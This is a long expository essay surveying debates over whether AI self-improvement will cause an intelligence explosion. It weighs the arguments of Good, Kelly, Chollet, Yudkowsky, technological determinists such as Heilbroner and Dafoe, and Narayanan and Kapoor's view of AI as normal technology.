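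Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence. They need ten years to build a machine that scores 110, and would need sixty to build one that scores 120. The first machine can build the second in twenty years. That is three times as fast as people could, but the second step still takes twice as long as the first. Antigonus found the two claims conflated "shockingly often", including in an article by Bostrom.

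Walsh made a related distinction between skill at a task and the ability to improve that skill, which does not depend on where human intelligence ranks. People find it much easier to improve at one task than at learning in general. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but it had not improved deep learning. That observation is now dated, because AI systems do part of the research behind their successors.

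### Whether minds stand on a ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) denied that there is a single human level of intelligence to pass. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he objected to graphs like the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which treat intelligence as a quantity like loudness, low for a small animal and high for a genius. He compared them to the old ladder of evolution, which rises from fish through reptiles and mammals to people. He preferred a chart by the biologist David Hillis, in which life branches outward from a centre. Every living species sits on the rim, and bacteria have been reproducing successfully for as long as our own ancestors have.

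Kelly argued that minds vary in a similar way. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other respects. A calculator beats us at arithmetic, but we do not call it superhuman. Human intelligence is also specialised, having adapted to survival on this planet. Engineers cannot optimise every dimension of a machine at once, so Kelly expected a general-purpose mind to do each task worse than a specialised one.

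He therefore predicted "extra-human" minds rather than superhuman ones. Aircraft fly with propellers and fixed wings, as nothing in nature does, and he thought people would invent ways of thinking that don't occur in nature either. He compared the result to the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms over 500 million years ago, and rejected the comparison to a nuclear explosion. He thought a singularity was highly unlikely but not impossible.

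Someone could accept Kelly's picture of animal minds and still expect an explosion, because a machine does not need an animal's memory for buried acorns to design better machines. Chalmers restated the argument in terms of a single ability for such readers. Kelly's own comparison with physical strength also helps the proponents. He observed that no single machine beats the average person at every physical task, but machines as a class do. Industrialisation happened without a machine that could do everything, and an automated research workforce could likewise consist of specialised machines.

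Kelly also predicted that no AI would be general-purpose. A single language model can now write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems, though with uneven skill, so he drew too sharp a contrast between specialised tools and the all-purpose mind he thought impossible.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* and denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky objected in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including the vast number that contain no patterns, while our world contains many.

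Yudkowsky used methods of predicting coin tosses to show what "more general" can mean without reference to people. One method always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession uses the results so far. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). It therefore gives tails one chance in six after four heads and no tails, and heads about two chances in three after 150 heads and 75 tails. After a few hundred tosses of the 73 per cent coin, its estimate is close to the right answer, and it can adapt to any other bias.

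Laplace's rule still misses patterns. If the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person notices the repetition and predicts every toss. Yudkowsky placed people above Laplace's rule but below Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that learns any sequence a short program could generate but that nobody could run in practice.

The series is easy to order because each method handles nearly everything the previous one does. With real minds, often neither can do nearly everything the other can, as the squirrel shows. Yudkowsky's example therefore establishes that one mind can be more general than another, but not that Bostrom can place every mind on a single line.

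A definition proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter has the same difficulty. Everitt and colleagues, including Hutter, explain that under this definition an agent is more intelligent if it can reach more of its goals in more kinds of environment. Their wording mentions no species, but anyone who applies it has to decide how much weight to give each environment, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

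Kelly also asked what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us". He argued that other physical quantities are finite, so intelligence probably is too. Proponents reply that this suggestion is itself anthropocentric, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit for all possible minds lay at or just above the human level. It also fits poorly with Kelly's claim, in the same essay, that human intelligence occupies a corner of a vast space of possible minds. Walsh was more careful. He saw no reason to think that we are close to the limit, but little reason to think that it must be far beyond us.

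In a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet also compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder". Once a ball is nearly spherical, he wrote, any improvement is marginal. The comparison makes a limit on intelligence easy to imagine, but it doesn't show how close humans already are to it.

The counter-charge does not rebut every forecast of a slowdown near human level. The shortage of human training data that Chan and colleagues discuss could cause such a slowdown. Someone who expects a slowdown for this reason bases the forecast on how engineers train AI systems and need not think human minds are special.

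### Science as a system that already improves itself

Chollet's main argument is that the brain is only one part of the system that does the thinking, which also includes a body, an upbringing, other people and a culture. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence. A gifted person born ten thousand years ago would have had no writing, a small vocabulary and few intellectual challenges. Even today, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances. He concluded that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do.

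If Chollet was right, a better artificial brain would bring only modest gains. No individual can build a human-level AI, but a civilisation, with its books, computers and mathematics, might do so over a long period. He expected civilisation to produce superhuman AI in this way, but he did not expect that AI to produce a greater one by itself, any more than one person could.

Chollet's evidence for a slow process was science, which already improves itself because researchers use discoveries to make better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he judged its progress to be roughly linear. Physicists, he thought, achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, training takes longer and each researcher's field becomes narrower. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he added that improving one part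 of the system makes another part the bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies similar reasoning to AI development and forecasts progress "more linear than exponential", because friction at many points weakens the self-improvement loop.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had not sped up in recent history, but he blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect a single unified agent to have. He also pointed out that world economic output has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks. That is a good answer to Chollet's statement that no complex real-world system can grow exponentially, but it is a poor argument for an intelligence explosion, because the economy grows by only a few per cent a year.

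To test the claim that brains are not the bottleneck, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster. They have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that limited computing power might hold their progress to fifty times the normal rate, which would still be an enormous gain. Chollet could dispute this guess, but to maintain that brains are no bottleneck at all, he would have to say that the gain was close to nothing.

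Kelly used the name "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He objected that experiments on cells can go no faster than the cells' metabolism allows, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. He applied the objection to inventing minds too, since that takes experiments, data, and trial and error as well as thought. The objection is weaker there than in cancer research, because many AI experiments are programs that run on computers, though they still require time and scarce computing power.

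Yudkowsky used the counter-charge again when he discussed people with high IQs. All human beings, he wrote, occupy "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so his life is little evidence of what such a brain could do. Yudkowsky proposed that an argument against superhuman intelligence fails if it also implies that people cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees, like people, depend on their bodies, groups and surroundings, and this dependence did not prevent people from becoming far more capable.

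The test is useful for identifying arguments that prove too much, but it is little help in judging how quickly an advantage in intelligence leads to new technology. People took a very long time to turn their advantage over chimpanzees into rockets, and they did it largely by building up knowledge across generations. Chollet could cite the same history to support his own view.

Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, as an example of a machine that outdid a whole civilisation. It played the board game Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything that human players had learned. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could practise entirely inside a computer, and most sciences cannot be practised that way. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to reason or do science, though both his examples of machines that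 beat civilisation came from board games. Besides, people built AlphaGo Zero with the accumulated knowledge and equipment of a civilisation, as Chollet would expect.

### Intelligence as the property of a society

If civilisation does much of the thinking, a single mind may be the wrong place to look for an intelligence explosion. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, had already replaced Good's explosion with an "intelligence expansion" that began when humans started making tools, about 2.5 million years ago. They described society as a network of agents that could include people, machines, companies and cities, and held that interactions among these agents shape society far more than the agents' individual characteristics do. They considered even the attempt to quantify intelligence "highly misleading".

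Their account also has a feedback loop. Tools, including language and science, help people understand their surroundings and therefore change them, and the changes create problems that require better understanding. For example, farming allowed people to settle, and settlements then needed storage, buildings and a division of labour. The whole society improves itself, as the machine does in Good's argument. Veitas and Weinbaum also warned that society may change faster than its members can understand it, which would make it less stable.

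The fullest recent statement of this objection is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in *Science* by three members of a Google research team. They think the familiar picture of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They also find it unclear what "human scale" means, since human intelligence is already collective.

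In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit of thought rather than an upgrade to individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of the group. Language let each generation inherit what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored social intelligence in institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the wider economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

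They regard AI as the next step in this sequence, because language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication. They also cite their own research, in which reasoning models appeared to conduct debates among several points of view. They foresee billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine the results. They compare this kind of growth to a city's.

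A proponent of the explosion can accept most of this. Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's reply, nine years before the *Science* essay, that it matters little whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, as long as it pursues goals coherently when seen from outside. The workforce that Chan and colleagues describe consists of millions of copies, but its feedback loop is still the one Good described. Evans and colleagues reject the single mind, but they expect intelligence to become radically more powerful and say that the intelligence explosion "is already here".

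A proponent can also reply that a society of agents is itself a human model. The skull limits the size of human brains and speech is slow, so forming larger groups was one of the few ways people could become more capable. Machines have neither limit. Yudkowsky had warned Chollet against drawing general laws from "squishy little brains yelling at each other". His example was a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four masters. A single game is slight evidence, but it shows that adding minds can be an inefficient way to add ability.

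The institutions that Evans and colleagues recommend are human ones too. They want digital equivalents of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies, in which an agent's role matters more than its identity, much as a court needs a judge, whoever that is. They also want government AI systems to check those of private companies and of other branches of government, on the model of the American constitution.

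Evans and colleagues have two defences against the charge that they are merely projecting human society onto machines. The first is that cooperation among specialised parts is much older than humanity, as shown by major evolutionary transitions such as the one in which single cells joined to form bodies. The second is that present systems learn from human communication and may well inherit its social form. Both defences support the prediction that there will be many agents better than they support the prediction that people will keep a place among them. Evans and colleagues say that humans will remain in the loop, but a society made up entirely of machines would fit the evolutionary history they cite equally well.

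### The premises at stake

The claim that human level is nothing special does not by itself refute any of Chalmers's three premises. If machines can begin to improve themselves below human level, an explosion could start earlier. If the threshold is well above human level, people might build an AI+ whose successors stop improving, and the amplification premise, that superintelligence follows from AI+, would be false. The premises that people will build human-level AI and then AI+ would be unaffected, and Walsh accepted both. His charge of circularity removes one argument that people are clever enough to start the process, but it does not show that they are not.

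If Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, Good's opening premise fails, because no machine will surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Chalmers's terms AI+ and AI++ also lose their clear meaning. Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity still stands, and so does the version of the argument about a single design ability. Its defenders would then have to show that better design brings gains in the other abilities people care about, which is harder if those abilities vary independently.

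If Chollet's account of intelligence is right, the proportionality thesis is false, because a more intelligent machine in the same surroundings would be only slightly better at designing its successor. His account would also undermine Good's step from one machine to the next, because the first ultraintelligent machine would have to outdo the whole civilisation that designed it. Chollet did not dispute the premises about human-level AI and AI+, since he expected civilisation to create machines more intelligent than any one person.

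If Evans and colleagues are right, the argument loses only its assumption that the designer is a single machine. Every premise can apply to a growing society of agents, and an explosion follows if each enlarged society is sufficiently better at improving AI than the one before. Good's conclusion that machines will leave human intelligence far behind would fail only if people remained indispensable to that society.

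## Technology as a process with its own direction

Good and most of his critics ask how clever a machine must be before it can improve on itself. An older tradition, technological determinism, puts much less emphasis on the designer. On this view, each invention grows out of earlier ones, other people would have made much the same inventions if the actual inventors had never lived, and machine intelligence is the next in the series. Its supporters have come to it from biology, sociology and economics.

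### From Butler's machines to Kelly's technium

The future novelist Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he published a dialogue about the theory in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, in late 1862, and followed it on 13 June 1863 with a letter under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as primitive forms of mechanical life and the machinery of Butler's day as their descendants. Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors because they kept giving machines more power and ability to regulate themselves. Machines already helped to make other machines. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought the machines would probably treat them well.

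In Butler's account, each owner prefers a better engine, and together these preferences produce an outcome that nobody chose, without any machine having to outthink its makers. Butler ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, and its analogy between machines and animals is loose, since steam engines do not reproduce by themselves.

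The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a similar argument without appealing to biology. In *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954), he used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether in a factory or an advertising agency. He thought that once one method is measurably better than the others, nobody really chooses it. For example, surgeons who become able to perform a new operation will perform it. Ellul also expected technique to grow geometrically, because many people make small improvements and each improvement makes several others possible. This feedback loop resembles Good's, but it involves methods of every kind and requires no exceptional mind.

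Langdon Winner, a political theorist, made the idea less mysterious in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) by arguing that people can lose control of a technology that has no will of its own. They build a system for one purpose, come to depend on it, and then change their purposes to suit the system, which Winner called reverse adaptation. Technologies also have unintended effects, so a society may drift in no particular direction.

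Kelly (2010) argued that technology has a direction. In *What Technology Wants* he called the whole connected system of tools, methods and institutions the "technium". By its "wants" he meant tendencies, like a plant's tendency to grow towards light, rather than conscious desires. He argued that if history started again, very similar inventions would appear in a very similar order, although their details would differ. Electric light would still arrive, for example, perhaps with a differently shaped bulb. Seven years later Kelly called superhuman AI a myth. This is consistent with his earlier view, because a fixed order of invention could produce many kinds of artificial mind without any of them starting an intelligence explosion.

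### Strong and weak determinism

Only strong determinists hold that technology dictates social change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a weaker form of determinism in which society also influences technology but technical momentum plays the larger role.

The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a weak form of technological determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner divided this into two claims: that technology develops in a fixed sequence, and that a given technology produces a given kind of society.

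Heilbroner accepted the first claim for any society that sets out to develop productive technology. Such a society cannot build hydroelectric plants before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power stations before it has had experience with electricity, because inventors depend on what people already know and what industry can make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam-driven machine in antiquity, but a useful steam engine requires large, accurate iron cylinders, and even Watt and Boulton struggled to fit the piston. Other industries must also be able to adapt to the new machine, which takes capital that builds up slowly. Heilbroner described Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator as "born too soon".

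Heilbroner was more cautious about the second claim. A steam-mill needs workers who keep fixed hours in one place and managers to supervise them, but these needs don't determine who owns it. The Soviet Union, which called itself socialist, had much the same industrial equipment as older capitalist countries. Heilbroner therefore recommended a "soft determinism". He expected the computer to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but could not say whether it would bring capitalists or commissars.

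Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, sorted the weaker claims into types in a 2015 article. He discussed them again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In what he calls technological politics, people use design to get their way, as when the planners of Paris built straight boulevards that made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Technological momentum means that past investment makes it expensive to change course, as when a city built for cars has to be converted for pedestrians. Another type is Winner's drift through unintended consequences. A determinist could accept all of these without believing that technology as a whole has a direction.

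Dafoe explains technology's long-run direction by military and economic competition. A society can ignore a new technology as long as its rivals do too. Once one group gains wealth or power from it, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. Historians have often said that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

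Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. Their government brought gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. Some gunsmiths kept making matchlocks, so Dafoe's claim that Japan lost the technology is too strong, but the country did fall far behind. When Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships in 1853, the old policy became untenable, and within about fifteen years a new government had begun to copy Western industry. Dafoe's second example is British electricity supply, which stayed in local hands until the pressure of war made this too costly and the country adopted a national grid.

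Both cases show competition overriding a society's preferences, but this can take a long time. Japan, protected by the sea, held out for some two centuries. A theory that allows such long delays may predict where technology will end up, but it is little help in predicting when. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, although he thinks fear of losing ground to an adversary still motivates governments.

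Scholars who study single inventions tend to find people making choices, while those who study whole civilisations tend to find trends that no one chose. Dafoe compares the first group to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who dismiss a colleague's claim that the moon raises the sea because the colleague cannot explain how. The comparison is a fair defence of looking for large patterns, but it does not show that any particular pattern is real. The moon's effect was also far easier to check than a trend across civilisations, because tides come in every day.

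### What independent invention proves

The best evidence for a fixed order of invention is that different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Brian Potter, in an essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily, gives the examples of Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who both patented integrated circuits in 1959. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on a single inventor, but that nobody can know it in advance. Heilbroner also cited simultaneous invention as evidence, but he was more hopeful about forecasting. He thought many scientists would be willing to predict the general capabilities of technology twenty-five or even fifty years ahead.

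Ogburn also argued that better brains cannot be the cause of cultural change, because human biology changes very slowly and culture changes quickly. The psychologist Floyd Allport set out this argument in *Social Change* (1924), a critical analysis of Ogburn's theory. On this view, culture changes as the stock of materials and ideas that inventors draw on grows. If this is right, technology can accelerate without any rise in intelligence, and for most of history it did. Proponents of an intelligence explosion can accept that, because Ogburn had no case in which inventors' brains improved, and his evidence leaves open what would happen if they did.

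A list of multiple inventions is good evidence that a particular inventor was replaceable, but much weaker evidence that the invention had to happen. This is partly because such lists leave out the inventions that only one person made and the ones that nobody made. The inventors were also rarely fully independent. Kelly notes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. That supports Ogburn's view that ideas come from a common stock, but it also makes the two discoveries weaker evidence of inevitability than two fully independent ones would be.

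The case for inevitability also depends heavily on how broadly one describes an invention. Heilbroner quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Inventors in those fields shared a goal but pursued it with different designs. A determinist can claim that the goal was inevitable, but we learn little from that about which design will win.

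Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton took Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue and found that who invented what looked almost random. The numbers of inventions with two, three or more inventors followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. If an invention has λ independent inventors on average, the probability that it has exactly *k* is

*P(k)* = λ*ᵏ*e^(−λ) / *k*!

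Kelly took the fit as a sign that inventors are interchangeable. But the same formula also gives a probability for *k* = 0, the possible inventions that nobody made. Suppose a list contains three times as many double inventions as triple ones. The ratio *P*(3)/*P*(2) equals λ/3, so λ is 1 and *P*(0) is about 37 per cent, which means that more than a third of the inventions possible in that period did not appear in it. If λ is 3, the share falls to 5 per cent.

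On this model, how inevitable a discovery or invention is depends on how many capable people are trying to make it. The sociologist Robert Merton stated the theory with this condition in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), writing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators concentrate on the problem. Developments within the science or social needs may draw their attention to it. A society that directs its researchers elsewhere could therefore leave a possible invention unmade for a long time, unless a rival makes it first.

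### The prediction for machine intelligence

The theory predicts that machine intelligence will arrive soon after its components do. The most important component is probably cheap computation. Dafoe points out that researchers had the basic methods for training neural networks long before those methods had much effect, apparently because computing cost too much. The breakthrough could not have come much earlier. It was also unlikely to come much later, because once any doctoral student can afford to experiment, somebody will find what works. The period in which the breakthrough was likely to happen therefore did not depend on any single genius or company.

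Several groups should then reach similar results at about the same time, since they use the same components and compete for the same advantage. Heilbroner observed that technology makes few sudden leaps, so each system will probably be a modest advance on the last. People will hand over work to machines whenever that is profitable, whether or not anyone sets out to build a superintelligence. Machine intelligence could come to dominate the economy this way without any machine improving itself.

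Good's account differs at nearly every point:

| | Good | Deterministic account |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist first | A machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual task | Cheap computing, data and methods of learning |
| Who builds it | Whoever makes the first such machine | Several competing groups, at about the same time |
| What drives later progress | Each machine's greater skill at designing the next | A growing stock of methods, which rivals must adopt |
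| Pace | An explosion | No definite pace, but mostly small steps |
| What people can influence | Whether the first machine is docile | Details and dates, but not the general outcome |

Walsh's objection that nothing special happens at human level does not affect the deterministic account, which has no such threshold and in which even the inventors are replaceable. But the account predicts much less than the intelligence-explosion argument. A fixed order of invention is compatible with fast growth, slow growth or a long halt, and even if people will build whatever is possible and profitable, superintelligence may not be possible. Predicting a singularity still requires something like Good's loop.

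The two accounts can be combined. The automated researchers that Chan and colleagues describe might appear in several companies in the same year and then speed up progress in all of them. The gap between companies would help to distinguish the accounts. If better machines drive progress, the company with the best machine should pull further ahead with each generation, whereas the others should keep catching up if the common stock of knowledge drives it. A close race would be weaker evidence than it looks, however, because researchers change employers and read one another's papers.

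### The case from inside the AI industry

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever it now chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. They think AI that fully replaces workers is inevitable because it is worth far more than AI that assists them. For example, a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

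The examples of simultaneous invention are sound, but they prove less than proponents of the view that technology has its own direction claim. Among the best is aluminium smelting. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, but both had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, so they came to the telephone from the same commercial problem. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937, but Whittle had applied for his patent in 1930 and spent years without adequate backing. The jet engine may have been inevitable, but when it arrived depended partly on funding.

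Barnett and colleagues compare Spain with the Aztecs to show that isolated societies converge. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, a hereditary nobility and the concept of zero. Some of this is real convergence, but Spain got zero from India by way of the Arab world. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on small figurines but never on carts, and they built great stone cities before they had metal tools, which is hard to reconcile with a single path of development. When Cortés landed, after more than ten thousand years of separation, the two civilisations had reached very different points, and the Aztecs had no iron, guns or ocean-going ships.

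Other examples are failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchs failed to contain the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home, and the United States gave up its restrictions on strong encryption within five years. In each case the technology already existed and was fairly easy to copy, so these failures show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but they are weaker evidence of whether governments could stop one from being developed. Nuclear weapons are a better test, because they offer an enormous advantage and have no substitute. Several states built them despite international efforts to prevent it, as Barnett and colleagues say, but most states never have. That fits the weaker claim that somebody will build such a technology, which may be enough in the case of AI.

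They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that its absence after one generation is weak evidence against the theory, because a country would wait decades or longer for any competitive benefit. This is reasonable, but it narrows the theory to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. People usually learn how large a technology's advantage is by building it. If a society gave up such a technology early enough, nobody would know that it counted against the theory.

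Their most relevant example is their only one from AI. From the revenue of the chip company Nvidia, they infer that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This agrees with Dafoe's argument about timing, but it is a single case, and Nvidia's revenue reflects what customers decided to buy. The supply of computing power depends partly on investors' belief in AI, so it is not an independent cause of when such a model appears. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a related remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that influential people believe it does.

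Barnett and colleagues hold that people can choose only whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at Mechanize and "help accelerate the inevitable". Delays such as the training pauses of 2026 are therefore not evidence against their view. But the singularity thesis is a claim about speed, and they concede that speed is partly up to us.

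The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects to their treatment of humanity as permanently unable to act together. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he grants that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent today, but argues that its capacity for deliberate action could grow, and that a civilisation with this capacity could choose which technologies to pursue. The competition Dafoe describes would make this hard, since any group that holds back must trust its rivals to do the same. But competition forces a society to adopt a technology only while some rival is free to adopt it first, so coordination would have to remove that freedom.

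## Accounts in which institutions set the pace

Dafoe answered historians who say that technology merely opens a door by arguing that competition forces societies through it. The historian Alex Roland, in a book that Jedlička draws on, uses the same image to defend human choice. He says that people choose once when they invent something and again when they adopt it. Writers who hold that society shapes technology base much of their case on the choice to adopt. If people and institutions are slow to adopt a very capable machine, it could exist for decades before it changed much.

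### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to have effects on that scale, spread over decades. They reject both technological determinism and the picture of AI as a separate species.

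They divide the path from the laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption occurs when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, sometimes only after laws, norms and organisations have changed. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The language model is the method, and a code editor with built-in AI is the product. Early adopters make simple apps with the editor, and after society has fully adapted, people might each have software closely tailored to them.

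Every stage has its own limits on speed. Innovation is slow where developers cannot simulate the task and mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests, and the tests produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round of testing could expand. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra separated two delays. Developers have to wait for the failures they need to learn from, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects. Developers may also have to repeat the process in every industry, or even every company, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

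Adoption is slowest where errors can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool that the software company Epic sold to American hospitals shows why caution is reasonable. It was designed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

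New technologies can spread slowly even when they endanger nobody. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they learned, through experiment, to redesign their buildings around production lines, change how they hired and trained workers, and give workers more autonomy.

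None of this assumes that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) objected to readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed them. They wrote that neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's sympathy for the thesis, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Most news about AI models therefore can't undermine the thesis, but only evidence about how AI is used can test it.

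Their argument about self-improvement is less persuasive. They don't think self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI by improving its own design. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, takes this to mean that each advance must wait until the previous one has been widely deployed. That is plausible for cars and medicine, but much less so for programming and AI research, where a laboratory can build a tool, try it on its own work and improve it without waiting for customers. Second Thoughts also mentions the suggestion that a superhuman programmer might acquire general skills that would let it advance in other fields with little feedback. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress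 faces strict speed limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed their claim in 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson had argued that the fiercest disputes over AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. Cars changed the world, Thompson (2026) wrote, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He accepted the case for slow effects on jobs but not for calm about misuse. In a reply that May in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) stressed that the two cases rest on different arguments. Slow diffusion delays effects on employment but not misuse, because someone who uses AI to attack a computer network need not wait for an organisation to change how it works. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

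They also acknowledged growing evidence that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Their example was Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had published neither the code nor the logs, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. In 2025 they had described unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents, so acknowledging this evidence was a real concession about innovation, though not about diffusion.

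### Adoption outside the laboratory and research inside it

Whether people are adopting AI slowly depends on whether one counts users or the time they spend using it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, two years or less after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But a computer was expensive, and most users of generative AI used it rarely. It took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours and raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the productivity range imply that AI made those hours 25 per cent more productive, so the range reflects uncertainty about how much people used it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes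 that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Both accounts can be right, because a product can gain users very quickly even if each uses it for only a few minutes a week.

Figures from 2026 also show wide but shallow use. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis that August, discusses a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026*, from the consultancy McKinsey the same month, reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This is consistent with the history of electrification, although the companies were judging their own results and a year is a short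 time to reorganise a large firm.

AI companies themselves behave as though adoption takes work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help farmers use its models for tasks like deciding how much pesticide to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reluctant admission that a company cannot simply build a superintelligence and rely on it to remove the obstacles to adoption.

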